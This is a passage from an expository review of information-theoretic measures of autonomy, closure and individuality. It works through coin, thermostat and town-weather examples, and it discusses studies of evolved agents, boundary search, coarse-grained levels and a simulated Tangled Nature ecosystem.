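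A* avoids this by ignoring the environment, but it doesn't help much here. A* is 0.08 bits for the powerful heater and 0.19 bits for the weak one, although the powerful heater is the one in control. The switch changes position more often when the heater is powerful, so its present position is less useful for predicting its next one.

All of the working thermostat's autonomy, at any history length, comes from holding the switch in place during mild spells. Nils Bertschinger's 2009 research report, also titled *Autonomy*, describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory. The thermostat shows why this relationship is awkward, since anything a system remembers about its environment is also part of the environment's past.

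### Who gets the credit?

*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) makes Ay and colleagues' conditions for choosing between the two measures more precise. A is appropriate if the environment's next state doesn't depend on the system, and A* if the system's next state doesn't depend on the environment.

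For the lamps, these conditions give sensible answers when one lamp copies the other. If S copies E, the right measure is A, which is 0, and if E copies S, the right measure is A*, which is 1. But when each lamp has its own timer, neither affects the other, so both conditions hold and the two measures give opposite answers. Intuitively, a lamp on its own timer is autonomous, so 1 is the better answer, and A is 0 only because the two lamps happen to be in step.

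Neither condition holds for the thermostat with the powerful heater, because the thermostat and its room affect each other. For such cases, Ay and colleagues defined a causal version of the measure, which researchers can use if they know how the system and environment interact. But it doesn't resolve cases of synergy, in which neither the system nor the environment causes the outcome alone.

The coin a stranger turns over is such a case. Its A is 1 bit, but its next face depends as much on the stranger's toss as on its present face. Ingel and colleagues say it's unclear whether information that requires access to the environment should count towards autonomy. They speculate that the system's unique information, U_S, might be a better measure because it excludes both shared and synergistic information. For this coin U_S is 0, which seems right. But U_S is also 0 for a lamp on its own timer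 if the other lamp keeps in step with it, so using U_S would solve the problem of synergy but not that of shared information.

### Comparing the measures on evolved agents

*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compared these measures with many others on small artificial agents with fully known wiring. Each agent ran on a Markov Brain, a network of on/off units in which evolution shapes both the connections and each unit's rule. The agents had four or five sensors, up to four hidden units and three motor units.

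Their task was to follow a path on which symbols indicated left and right turns. In the easy version, each of two symbols always had the same meaning. In the memory versions, which used two or four symbols, Albantakis reassigned the meanings at random for every trial, so an agent would do best by working out the meanings and remembering them. Albantakis ran evolution 50 times for each version and took one agent from the last generation of each run. The analysis covered the 97 agents that completed all the paths: 50 from the easy version, 31 from the two-symbol memory version and 16 from the four-symbol version.

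All 97 agents were successful, but their hidden units were connected differently. In some agents, hidden units formed loops with one another. In others, signals passed between units in only one direction, although individual units could still feed back on themselves. Both designs evolved in all three versions of the task. A measure that differs mostly between tasks reflects what the agents are doing, while one that differs between agents solving the same task reflects how they do it.

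Albantakis used the agent's sensors as the environment and conditioned on their last four states. The agents were deterministic, so A_4 was the entropy left in the agent's state once the sensor history was known, as with the working thermostat. It was close to 0 bits in the easy version and about 1 bit in both memory versions. Albantakis thinks that in the two-symbol version this bit is probably the agent's memory of which symbol means left. A_4 was no higher with four symbols because none of those agents used both of the sensors needed to tell all four apart. Agents solving the same task had almost the same A_4 whatever their wiring.

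A* also differed between the versions and was highest in agents with loops. It correlated with A_4 at 0.85, but A_4 hardly varied within a task, so most of this correlation must come from differences between tasks. A* also correlated with the system's entropy at 0.99, so in these agents it measured little beyond how varied their activity was. NTIC and nC differed only slightly between the versions, so the measures of closure largely failed to detect the need for memory that A_4 detected.

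Albantakis also calculated causal measures by setting the units to every possible state, including states the agents never reached during the task. Causal A_4 correlated with ordinary A_4 at 0.70, but it varied considerably between agents solving the same task. Another causal measure estimates how much an agent's hidden units, rather than its sensors, caused its motor activity. This also varied widely within each version, and it didn't correlate with any of the other measures of autonomy. Two agents could therefore have the same A_4 while one acted mostly on its internal state and the other mostly on what it sensed.

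None of the measures of closure or dynamical complexity reliably shows whether an agent is a single system. Albantakis notes that they may give similar results for two independent modules and for one unified whole. Integrated information does depend on whether the agent is a single system. It measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another beyond what they do separately. But it is zero by definition for agents without loops between units, even those that completed every path, and it had no clear correlation with NTIC or nC. Researchers can calculate the causal measures only if they know the agent's complete mechanism.

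Long histories cause the same problem for the agents as for the thermostat. The agents learned what the symbols mean through their sensors, so a longer sensor history might reveal that meaning and reduce the 1 bit to zero. Albantakis warns that with a long enough history, A_m may capture only random noise in the system's units, as happened with the faulty switch. The sensor history also depends partly on where the agent moved, so conditioning on it may discount some of the agent's own influence, as it did for the powerful heater.

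Albantakis argues that researchers shouldn't discount memory altogether, because it frees a system from reacting only to the present moment. This is persuasive, since an agent that remembers what a symbol means depends less on its immediate surroundings than one that doesn't, even though it learned the meaning from those surroundings. But then no history length is the correct one to condition on. Conditioning on a short history attributes what the agent remembers to the agent, while conditioning on a long one attributes it to the environment, so A_m is hard to interpret without knowing m.

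## How is a boundary found among the possible ones?

The coin, hare and thermostat examples specified which variables were the system (S) and which were the environment (E). A visitor to an exoplanet who has only a table of measurements must find that boundary. Each variable goes into either S or E, and neither can be empty, so n variables allow 2ⁿ − 2 choices, as Bourrat (2023) notes in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*. That is 1,022 choices for ten variables, 1,048,574 for twenty, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. These counts cover only one candidate individual at a time. An observer who wants to sort all ten variables into any number of individuals has 115,975 ways to do it.

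### Growing the system

Krakauer and colleagues suggest starting with a small system, moving variables into it from the environment, and tracking the scores. If individuality doesn't rise, the new variable was unnecessary. If individuality rises and nC falls, the variable probably belonged inside.

Call the variable that moves V, and the rest of the environment R. Moving V changes nC in two ways. What V told about the system's next state used to count as information from outside, and now it doesn't. But V's own next state is now part of the system's next state, so anything new that R tells about it starts to count:

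nC (new) = nC (old) − I(S′;V|S) + I(V′;R|S,V,S′).

Expanding the system makes it more closed only if the flow it takes inside is larger than the flow it newly exposes. A row of four coins illustrates both flows. Someone tosses coin 1 every minute, and each other coin takes the face its left-hand neighbour showed a minute earlier. The observer starts with coin 4 and adds the others one at a time, moving left.

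| System | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| coins 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| coins 2, 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| all four | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The first move takes away one bit of nC, because coin 3 is no longer an outside influence on coin 4. It also adds one, because coin 2 is now an outside influence on coin 3. The second move does the same. Only the last move closes the system, since no other coin affects coin 1.

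Treating the whole row as one system seems reasonable here. But suppose the observer also includes a fifth coin, which has been lying untouched across the room. A* and A both rise to 4 and nC stays at 0, so according to the procedure the fifth coin was part of the individual too.

### Why the largest system always wins

The fifth coin is not a special case, because adding a variable can never lower A* or A. For A*, two applications of the chain rule prove it:

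I(S′,V′; S,V) = I(S′; S,V) + I(V′; S,V | S′)

= I(S′;S) + I(S′;V|S) + I(V′; S,V | S′).

The first term is the old A*, and the other two are conditional mutual informations, which can't be negative. The same argument works for A with R known throughout:

I(S′,V′; S,V | R) = I(S′;S|R,V) + I(S′;V|R) + I(V′; S,V | R,S′).

Here the first term is the old A, because the old environment consisted of R and V together.

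The system that contains every measured variable therefore has the highest possible A* and A, although other systems may tie with it. It also has nC = 0, because there is no environment left to supply information. Looking for high individuality and low nC together doesn't help, because no system scores better than the whole data set on either.

Krakauer and colleagues included this result in their 2014 preprint but still presented the growing procedure there as a natural way to find boundaries. They described the individual as the largest set of processes whose future can't be predicted any better by adding more. They argued that adding metabolism and behaviour to a description of someone's motor system should improve prediction, while adding a second person's limbs probably wouldn't.

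The limbs example works only if the prediction is always about the first person. In the formulas, the target grows along with the system. Once the system includes the second person's limbs, its future includes the future of those limbs, which their present position predicts well, so A* rises. Keeping the target fixed would solve this problem, because adding V would then add only I(S′;V|S), which is zero for a variable that has nothing to do with the system. But the observer would have to choose whose future to predict before starting the search, which is close to already knowing where the individual is.

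By 2020 Krakauer and colleagues acknowledged that the scores alone are not enough to find precise boundaries, which would also require a cost function, or *regularizer*, on the size of the system. They didn't propose one, and they left the search algorithm to future work.

### Three pairs of bits

Whether a penalty on size would be enough depends on what the search should find. A simple test uses three pairs of coins, with each pair unrelated to everything else in the data.

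Two untouched coins each keep the same face up, and neither affects the other. Each coin has an A* of 1, and together they have an A* of 2. Most people would want the search to treat them as separate.

An untouched coin has an A* of 1. Someone tosses a second coin every minute, so its A* is 0. Together the coins have an A* of 1, the same as the untouched coin alone, so the search should leave the tossed coin out.

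**A parity pair.** Someone tosses coin x every minute and then sets coin y so that the number of heads stays odd if it was odd and even if it was even. In symbols, y′ = x′ XOR x XOR y. Each coin on its own looks random, with an A* of 0. But the pair's parity never changes, so the pair has an A* of 1 if half of all such pairs are odd. This pair is the best candidate here for a unit with more than one part.

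The parity pair doesn't quite fit the theory if the boundary runs between x and y. Krakauer and colleagues assume that the next states of S and E are independent once their present states are known, and with that boundary they aren't. The problem doesn't arise when both coins are inside the system.

Maximizing A* joins the untouched coins and the parity pair, but doesn't determine whether to include the tossed coin. Keeping the target fixed would separate the untouched coins, but it would miss the parity pair. Nothing in the present predicts the next face of x, so a search that starts from x gains nothing by adding y, and the same holds with x and y swapped.

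### Charging for size

The simplest correction is to divide A* by the number of variables, as Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) do in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* to compare groups with different numbers of species. This excludes the tossed coin, because including it lowers the score from 1 bit per variable to half a bit. It also keeps the parity pair together, because the pair scores half a bit per coin and each coin alone scores zero. But it doesn't decide whether the untouched coins belong together, because the pair and each coin alone both score 1 bit per coin.

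The tie breaks if the coins differ at all. Suppose the second coin keeps its face only 90% of the time, which gives it an A* of 0.531. The average for the pair is then 0.77, and the reliable coin scores higher alone. For unrelated variables, the average can never exceed the highest single score, so dividing by size separates them unless their scores are equal.

A more serious problem is that the number of variables depends on how someone recorded the data. Someone could also record the parity pair as one variable with four states. Its size would then be 1 and its score would double, although nothing about the coins would have changed. Rajpal and colleagues write that comparing scores across data sets will require proper normalization techniques that don't exist yet.

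The other obvious correction is to subtract a fixed penalty for each variable, which seems to be the kind of regularizer Krakauer and colleagues have in mind. A penalty of 0.2 bits per variable excludes the tossed coin and keeps the parity pair. But the two untouched coins score 1.6 bits together and 0.8 each, so the search joins them. A larger penalty doesn't help. At exactly 1 bit per variable, one coin, two coins and no coins all tie at zero, and above 1 bit no coin is worth including.

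No penalty based only on the number of variables, however complicated, can separate the untouched coins and keep the parity pair together. Going from one coin to two raises A* by exactly 1 bit in both pairs, from 1 to 2 in the untouched pair and from 0 to 1 in the parity pair. If the penalty for the second variable is less than 1 bit, the search joins both pairs, and if it is more, the search splits both. So the regularizer can remove noise, but it can't distinguish two individuals from one.

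*A quantitative definition of organismality and its application to lichen* (Libby, Grochow and colleagues, 2016) addresses a similar difficulty. A lichen is a partnership between a fungus and an alga or a photosynthetic bacterium, and it isn't obvious whether the partners or the lichen should count as the organism. Libby and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of entity, including free-living algae and fungi, paired cells and whole lichen communities. They then compressed the twelve population counts into one to five summary variables, the candidate "organisms", and tested how well these predicted the proportions of two genotypes.

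Prediction improved with every variable added. Libby and colleagues point out that if accuracy were all that mattered, the best description would be the full, uncompressed one. They therefore penalize the computation needed to make the prediction. They keep the target fixed, so adding an unrelated coin to the description would increase the computation without improving accuracy.

The scientist chooses both the cost and the target. Libby and colleagues accept this because they think that what counts as an organism depends on the question being asked. Bourrat also thinks costs are essential and notes that Krakauer and colleagues consider only accuracy. He would accept a grouping if the error it introduces is below some threshold, but the threshold depends on the context. This position is reasonable for someone who regards individuals as useful summaries, but harder to accept for anyone who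 hoped that measurements alone would reveal where the individuals are.

### Comparing the whole with its parts

Requiring a low nC doesn't help with any of the three pairs, because every coin and every pair has nC = 0. This includes each half of the parity pair, since nothing can predict the next state of either coin on its own. The observer could look for the smallest closed systems instead of the highest A*. That would separate the untouched coins, but it would also split the parity pair and accept the tossed coin as a closed system with no individuality.

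A more promising rule subtracts the A* of each part from the A* of the whole, to test whether the whole predicts more than its parts do separately. For the untouched coins this is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so there is no reason to join them. For the untouched coin and the tossed coin it is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0, and for the parity pair it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. This is the only rule in the table that gets all three cases right.

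| Rule | Two untouched coins | Untouched and tossed coin | Parity pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest A* | joined | tie | joined |
| highest A* per variable | tie | apart | joined |
| highest A* minus 0.2 bits per variable | joined | apart | joined |
| highest A* with nC = 0 | joined | tie | joined |
| whole predicts more than its parts | apart | apart | joined |

With more than two variables, the observer has to decide what the parts are. For example, four coins that form two unrelated parity pairs have a joint A* of 2 bits, and each coin alone has 0, so the excess over the single coins is 2 bits. Each pair has an excess of only 1 bit, so the four coins together score highest even though the pairs are unrelated, which is the outcome the rule was supposed to prevent. The excess disappears if the four coins are compared with the two pairs instead, because 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

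The observer therefore has to calculate the excess for every way of splitting a candidate, and count only the smallest. Some versions of integrated information work this way. Checking every split adds a second search within the search over candidates, and a candidate with twenty variables can be split into two parts in 524,287 ways.

The comparison also depends on which score the observer uses. Suppose someone glues two coins together so that they always show the same face, and then leaves them alone. Each coin has an A* of 1 and so does the pair, so the excess is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The glued coins look less like a unit than two unconnected coins would, because subtracting both coins' scores removes the same bit twice. With A instead of A*, each glued coin scores 0, because the other coin already provides the same information. The pair still scores 1, so the excess is 1 and the coins count as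 a unit.

But A doesn't always join more than A* does. When a stranger turns over a coin, the coin and the toss together have an excess of 1 bit with A* and 0 with A. So A* joins the coin to the stranger's toss and separates the glued coins, while A does the opposite. The boundary therefore depends on the score, and the theory gives no rule for which one the search should use.

### Searching without trying everything

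Even with a rule for choosing the best boundary, nobody can check every candidate in a large data set. An observer can instead grow the system one variable at a time. With twenty variables, starting from one and testing every remaining variable at each step takes at most 190 tests, while checking every subset takes about a million.

But this search can miss individuals whose parts are informative only together. It finds the parity pair if it starts from one of the two coins, but not a parity trio, in which someone tosses two coins every minute and sets the third so that the number of heads stays odd or stays even. A* is 0 for any one or two of these coins and 1 for all three. A search that starts from one coin stops there because adding either of the others doesn't increase A*.

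Clustering is another shortcut. Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a program that looks for agents in unlabelled data. It first groups variables that have high mutual information with one another. Then it tests whether each group has a Markov blanket, a set of boundary variables that, once known, make the inside statistically independent of the outside. Since no real boundary is perfect, the program allows a small amount of remaining mutual information between the two. If the groups fail the test, it tries again with fewer groups.

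Zarncke tried the program on simple simulated agents in a shared environment. Agents that interacted or shared resources quickly merged into one. So did agents that did exactly the same thing, such as solar panels in different places all responding to the same sunlight. He found the second result counterintuitive at first but came to think it made sense. The panels match each other as the glued coins do, but because of shared sunlight rather than glue. Relying on mutual information between pairs of variables can also miss a group. The two coins in a parity pair carry no information about each other, now or a minute later, so the clustering step would have no basis for grouping them. Zarncke describes the algorithm as still combinatorial in the number of variables, so the original problem remains.

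Knowing something about the candidates can shorten the search more safely. For simple multicellular organisms, Bourrat suggests considering only groups of cells that are close together, since neighbours interact most. He notes that nerve, hormone and immune cells are exceptions. Assuming that neighbours interact most would also be a mistake for an ant colony, whose members can be far apart.

The model used by Rajpal and colleagues allows 1,024 species, which could form about 1.6 quadrillion groups of six. To avoid an exhaustive search, they sampled 10,000 combinations of species for each group size and averaged their scores. These averages can show which size of group predicts itself best, but not which species belong together.

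## How do the measures pick out a level of organization?

Choosing a boundary determines which variables belong to a candidate individual, but not how finely to describe them. An observer who treats an ant colony as the individual can still record every ant's position, the number of ants doing each job, or only the colony's total weight. There are usually far more possible levels of detail, or grains, than boundaries. For example, four coins can be divided into system and environment in 14 ways, but their 16 joint states can be grouped in about 10.5 billion ways.

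*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes scales from levels. A scale is a resolution at which someone measures. A level also needs a description that works, at least approximately, without the finer details. Blurring a photograph changes the scale but doesn't necessarily reveal a new level.

### When details stop mattering

Let X be the detailed state and M a summary of it, so that anyone who knows X also knows M. Write M′ for the summary's next value. The level that M describes is closed if

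I(M′; X | M) = 0.

The quantity measures how much better someone who already knows the summary can predict its next value by also looking at the details. It is zero when the details don't improve the prediction.

The formula includes the condition for closure towards the environment, nC = 0, as a special case. Suppose X consists of S and E, and the summary keeps S exactly and drops E. Then the leak is I(S′;E|S), which is nC. So drawing a boundary is one way of summarizing, in which the observer keeps some variables exactly and drops the rest.

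In the town example, let the summary M record whether each day is dry (clear or hazy) or wet (drizzle or downpour). Clear and hazy days both have a 90% chance of being followed by a dry day, so knowing which kind of dry day today is doesn't improve a prediction of whether tomorrow will be dry. Knowing whether a wet day is drizzle or downpour doesn't improve the prediction either, so the level is closed.

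Suppose instead that haze is a sign of changing weather, and only 50% of hazy days are followed by a dry day. A coin toss still decides whether a dry day is clear or hazy. For someone who knows only that today is dry, the chance of another dry day is the average, 70%, and the uncertainty about tomorrow is 0.881 bits. For someone who also knows about the haze, the uncertainty is 0.469 bits on clear days and 1 bit on hazy ones, or 0.734 on average. The details leak 0.147 bits on dry days and nothing on wet ones. Only a quarter of days are dry in the long run, so the leak averages 0.037 bits a day.

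### Lumpability

Probability theorists studied the same problem under the name *lumpability*. They asked when merging the states of a Markov process into blocks produces another Markov process. The condition, given by Kemeny and Snell's theorem and restated by Atay and colleagues, is that for any two blocks, every state in the first must have the same probability of moving into the second. The original town meets this condition, but the town with informative haze doesn't.

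However, dry and wet days in the second town still form a Markov process. The coin toss makes haze independent of earlier weather, so a record of past dry and wet days doesn't help predict whether a dry day is hazy. After a dry day, the chance of another is 70% whatever the earlier weather. This process is only *weakly* lumpable, because the 70% depends on how often dry days are hazy. If the record began on a day known to be hazy, the chance of a dry day next would be 50%. Kemeny and Snell's condition gives *strong* lumpability, which holds from any starting point.

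Closure therefore implies that the summary is Markov, but a Markov summary needn't be closed. Atay and colleagues derive an exact relationship when the detailed process is Markov:

I(M′; X | M) = I(M′; past M | M) + I(M′; X | M, past M).

The first term on the right is the summary's memory, or what its earlier values add to its present one. The second is what the details add to the full record. In the hazy town, all of the leak is in the second term. If haze lasted for days, a long dry spell would suggest that the air was clear, and some of the leak would be in the first term.

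Pfante, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) compared four ways of making the idea of a level precise, for discrete systems in which a coarse-graining links the levels. *Object oriented models vs. data analysis* (2015) lists four such conditions:

- informational closure, the zero-leak condition above;
- observational commutativity, which means that summarizing first and then watching the summary gives the same result as watching the details and then summarizing;
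- the existence of some rule for the summary that gives the same result in either order;
- Markovianity of the summary.

If the summary is a fixed function of the details, and every detailed state sometimes occurs, the first three conditions are equivalent to one another and to strong lumpability. Markovianity, which requires only that the summary be memoryless, is weaker, as the hazy town shows. A search for levels that tests only for Markovianity can accept a summary whose future depends on details it leaves out.

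### Levels as software

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) compare a closed level to a computer program. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on the states of individual electrons in the chip. They ask when natural systems have levels that are similarly independent of the material that runs them.

They use *ε-machines*, from the field of computational mechanics. Two possible histories of a process belong to the same group, called a causal state, if they give the same forecast for everything that follows. The ε-machine consists of these causal states and the probabilities of moving between them. The original town has four kinds of day but only two causal states, because clear and hazy days give the same forecast, as do drizzle and downpour.

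Rosas and colleagues define three kinds of closure:

- *Informational closure* means that the summary's past predicts its future as well as the detailed past does.
- *Causal closure* means that the detailed histories, grouped by what they predict about the summary, match the groups formed from the summary's own histories.
- *Computational closure* means that merging causal states of the detailed ε-machine produces the summary's ε-machine.

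Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. If the summary depends only on the present detailed state, both also imply computational closure, but computational closure doesn't imply either of them. "Causal" is a strong word for a grouping based on forecasts. Rosas and colleagues accept that the grouping is guaranteed to predict the effects of interventions only if the observer has measured the whole system.

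Their definitions use the summary's entire past, while the leak formula above uses only its present value. The difference matters if tomorrow's weather depends on yesterday's as well as today's. A summary consisting of each day's weather then fails the one-step test but passes the test with the full past, because its past values include yesterday's weather.

Rosas and colleagues looked for closed levels in standard models, mostly by mathematical argument rather than from measurements.

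| Model | Detailed state | Closed summary |
|---|---|---|
| gas in two connected chambers | the chamber each molecule is in | the number of molecules in one chamber |
| magnet whose energy treats all spins alike | the direction of every spin | the total energy |
| walker on a network of clusters | the node the walker is on | the cluster, or just the cluster's size |
| people moving between places | where each person is | the number of people at each place |
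| Hopfield network, a model of memory | the state of every neuron | the similarity to each stored pattern |

In the gas model, for example, each step picks a molecule at random and may move it to the other chamber. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, the next move is three times as likely to go from left to right as from right to left, whichever 30 they are. An exact simulation of the number on the left therefore doesn't need to track individual molecules.

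These results show that closed levels exist in models whose rules are known. Finding them in measured data is harder. Rosas and colleagues say that the main obstacle to applying the theory to large real systems is estimating large ε-machines.

### Constants and noise also pass

A constant summary, such as one that calls every day "weather", is perfectly closed because its next value is certain and the details can't improve the prediction. Pure noise is also closed, because nothing predicts it. In the original town, a summary that groups clear with drizzle and hazy with downpour records only the coin toss. This summary is useless, but it passes the test as well as the one that groups days into dry and wet.

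Four kinds of day can be grouped in 15 ways, 7 of which are closed. Four of these keep dry and wet days apart: the full list of four kinds, the two lists that merge only the dry or only the wet kinds, and the division into dry and wet. Each carries 0.531 bits about its own next value. The other three carry none. Two record only coin tosses, and the third is constant.

One remedy is to require both a leak of zero and an I(M;M′) greater than zero. This rejects the constant and the two noise summaries, but it still leaves four levels where there seems to be only one. Rosas and colleagues prefer to compare ε-machines. The four informative summaries all have the same two causal states, and the other three have only one, so this method reduces the seven closed summaries to one real level and one trivial one.

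A summary that never changes can still be informative. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a ring of binary cells in which each cell's next state is the XOR of its own state and its two neighbours' states. If the number of "on" cells starts odd, it stays odd, and if it starts even, it stays even. When the starting states are random, this parity carries 1 bit of information about its own future. Under a different rule, which XORs each cell's state with that of only one neighbour, the parity is always even and so carries no information.

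### Where closed levels come from

In a follow-up, *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, Rosas (2025) proposes symmetry as a source of closed levels. In the original town, you could swap the labels "clear" and "hazy" without changing any probabilities. If a Markov process has such a symmetry, merging the states that the symmetry exchanges gives a closed summary. Atay and colleagues had already described symmetry as a sufficient condition for lumpability. Rosas adds that a system with several symmetries has a hierarchy of closed levels, because using more of the symmetries merges more states.

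Rosas tested this on simulated Hopfield networks of 20 by 20 neurons, which stored 24 patterns: the letters G, J and R in every rotation and mirror image. One closed level records only how much evidence there is for each letter, and a finer one also records whether the letter is reflected. Rosas used each level's present state to predict its state 250 steps later. The levels based on symmetry did substantially better than random groupings of the same size. However, random groupings are easy to beat, and Rosas had built the symmetries into the patterns. The experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that organisms or colonies get their levels this way.

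### Searching for independent variables

Often nobody knows the rules or the symmetries and has to look for levels in data. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) suggested searching for the summary whose future the details help least to predict. Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, developed this into a general method, and the journal version appeared in 2023. They call a summary dynamically independent if the transfer entropy from the details to the summary is zero:

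I(M′; past X | past M) = 0.

The transfer entropy from the measurements to a summary, called dynamical dependence, measures how much the measurements help predict the summary's future beyond what the summary's own past predicts. A computer can vary the summary, for instance by changing the weights in a weighted sum of the measurements, until it finds one with low dynamical dependence.

Two neighbouring rooms make a simple example. Let a and b be how much warmer each room is than the air outside. Every minute,

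a′ = 0.8a + 0.1b + noise and b′ = 0.1a + 0.8b + noise.

Neither room is dynamically independent, since each warms the other. Adding the equations shows that, apart from noise, the sum shrinks to 0.9 of its value each minute, and subtracting them shows that the difference shrinks to 0.7. Both the sum and the difference are dynamically independent. The sum is a natural description of the two rooms as one heated space, but few people would call the difference a level of organization.

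According to *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024), researchers had so far applied the method only to linear systems, like these rooms. Milinkovic, Barnett and colleagues (2025) then tried it on a simulated five-node brain network in *Capturing the emergent dynamical structure in biophysical neural models*. They varied how strongly the nodes influenced one another and added noise to counteract this coupling. Summaries were least independent where the coupling and noise were in balance, and most independent at the extremes.

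One of those extremes occurs when the nodes don't influence one another at all, so each node is an independent variable by itself. A summary can therefore be highly independent because the system is five separate things, which seriously limits the method's use for finding individuals.

### Summaries that are good enough

Exact closure is too strict a requirement for living things, so Bourrat allows some error, up to a threshold. He treats a higher-level individual as a summary of lower-level entities, such as cells, and measures the summary's error by comparing two predictions. To make the "truthful" prediction, you work out what every cell will do and then summarize the result. You can also summarize the cells first and predict from that summary alone, which gives the "projected" prediction. The error is the difference between the two, and requiring it to be zero gives the commutativity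 condition that Pfante and colleagues studied.

Bourrat's example is a population of cells swimming in different directions. Three neighbouring cells head towards 240°, 220° and 200°, and replacing them with one large cell heading towards 220° misstates no cell's direction by more than 20°. Three other cells head towards 350°, 240° and 80°. Bourrat averages these to about 223°, which is wrong by up to 143°, so he wouldn't merge the cells. Part of that error comes from averaging the angles as ordinary numbers, which doesn't average the movements. If the three cells swim at the same speed, their average movement is towards about 355°. A large prediction error can therefore mean that the observer grouped the wrong cells or summarized their directions badly.

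A small error can also be misleading. Bourrat imagines a dish with food in its four corners. Neighbouring cells swim towards the same corner, so a summary predicts them well even though the cells don't interact. He suggests checking whether the same grouping works for other traits, such as avoiding light. But his example doesn't distinguish these cells from connected ones, because cells avoiding a light in the middle of the dish also head for the corners, so neighbours still move together. He also suggests checking that the error stays small in every state of the environment. This works better, provided that some of those states would make unconnected cells move in different directions, as food dropped between them would.

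Bourrat uses summaries because they take less computation. Suppose a computer can perform 100 operations and needs one for each entity at each step. It can follow ten cells for 10 steps, or two groups of cells for 50. Beyond the tenth step, it can make predictions only about groups. Bourrat argues that this is why biologists treat multicellular organisms as real things rather than as convenient summaries, and he calls their status "quasi-ontological". He uses the same idea to explain evolutionary transitions, such as the one from single cells to multicellular life, though these also raise questions about causes.

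This explains why biologists talk as they do, but it makes individuality depend partly on how much computing power they have. With a faster computer, they could follow all ten cells for 50 steps and would no longer need the groups, even though the cells had not changed.

### Summaries made by the parts

Jessica Flack, one of the researchers behind the theory of individuality, treats the components of a biological system as its observers. As Krakauer and colleagues describe her proposal, the components summarize what happens around them and adjust their behaviour to match. A monkey in a troop, for example, might do better to act on how often a rival usually wins than on the result of the rival's last fight, because the usual rate changes slowly while individual results fluctuate. A new level of organization consolidates when slow variables become better predictors for the components than the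 fluctuating details, and the components' estimates of those variables converge.

This goes further than closure, because it explains how a level could strengthen itself. If every monkey acts on roughly the same ranking, the ranking becomes more stable and predicts what will happen better. The idea also makes the choice of summary less arbitrary, since a biologist can try to find out which summary the animals use. But Krakauer and colleagues don't test the idea, and a test would have to show that the components respond to the slow variable rather than merely correlate with it.

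Slowness and closure are also different properties. A lamp that alternates between on and off every minute changes at every step, yet its present state predicts its next one perfectly. In the hazy town, wet and dry spells usually last for days, but the wet-or-dry summary isn't closed, because it omits details that would help predict its next state.

### Can several levels be individuals at once?

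Closed levels can coexist. The walker on a network of clusters has at least three: the node, the cluster that contains it, and the size of that cluster. Suppose the network has two clusters of 10 nodes and three of 20. Someone who knows only that the walker is in a cluster of 10 can predict the size of its next cluster as well as someone who knows the exact node.

These levels are nested because each one discards more detail about the same walker, whereas cells are nested in a body because the body contains them. A cell's state and the body's temperature are both summaries of everything in the body, but neither can be worked out from the other. A hierarchy of closed summaries therefore doesn't by itself provide the nested individuals that Krakauer and colleagues want.

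A closed level isn't necessarily an individual. The number of molecules in a chamber is closed, but a chamber of gas is a poor candidate for an organism. "Clusters of 10 nodes" is a closed category even if the clusters are at opposite ends of the network. Anil Seth, who co-developed dynamical independence, told Quanta Magazine that having a useful coarse-grained description isn't enough even to define an emergent phenomenon. Rosas and colleagues note that theoretical biologists have often considered causal closure necessary but not sufficient for living systems.

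Another problem is how to count synchronized processes. Rosas and colleagues point out that if a system contains two perfectly synchronized copies of a process, each copy is a closed level. They want to count the two as one because they perform the same computation. This makes sense for software, since two computers can run the same program. But two lamps on separate timers are still two lamps, even if they always switch together, and biologists who want to count individuals would likewise get the wrong number by merging the copies.

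## What have the measures found in simulations and living cells?

Few researchers have computed these scores for systems more complicated than coins and lamps. Albantakis computed them for small evolved agents, Rajpal and colleagues for groups of species in a simulated ecosystem, and Takashi Ikegami, Hiroki Kojima and Akiko Kashiwagi for living cells.

### A simulated ecosystem

Rajpal and colleagues used the Tangled Nature model, a well-studied simulation of evolution in which species help or harm one another. A string of ten binary digits represents the genome of each of the 1,024 possible species. Any given effect of one species on another exists with a probability of 25%, and its strength is a random number J between −1 and 1. The fitness of species i is

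(33/N) Σ J_ij n_j − N/143,

where n_j is the population of species j and N is the total population. The first term adds up the help and harm from other species, and the second is the cost of crowding. At each step, a random individual dies with a probability of 20%, and a random individual reproduces with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−fitness)). With these numbers, a species that gets no help from others can only hold its own while the total population is below about 200.

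Each digit of an offspring's genome can flip, and any flip puts the offspring in a different species from its parent. At a mutation rate of 0.05 per digit, this happens to 40% of offspring.

At low mutation rates, the ecosystem soon settles into a small set of species that lasts for many generations. Eventually a disruptive mutant appears, some of the species die out, and the ecosystem reorganizes around a new set. Higher mutation rates lengthen these periods of reorganization. At a rate of 0.042 they take up half the time, and at rates of about 0.05 or higher no stable set forms.

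Rajpal and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times at each mutation rate, for 100,000 generations per run. For a group of K species, S is the list of the group's K population sizes, and the score is A* divided by K.

| Mutation rate | Group size with the highest score |
|---|---|
| up to 0.03 | 5 to 6 species |
| 0.04 | 3 species |
| 0.042 and 0.045 | 1 species |
| above 0.05 | none, as the scores fall to zero |

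At low mutation rates, groups of every size from 3 to 9 scored higher than single species. Rajpal and colleagues describe a trade-off in which stable conditions let groups persist together, but near the limit only single species remain predictable, and only briefly.

Rajpal and colleagues also ran a version in which every species affects every other with the same weight. Groups larger than two had no advantage in that version, so the advantage depends on the pattern of interactions. In the original version, the interactions within groups of six were strongly lopsided, with a prominent predator-prey relationship. They call these groups "cooperating", even though such a group includes a predator and its prey.

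### Six thermometers in a room

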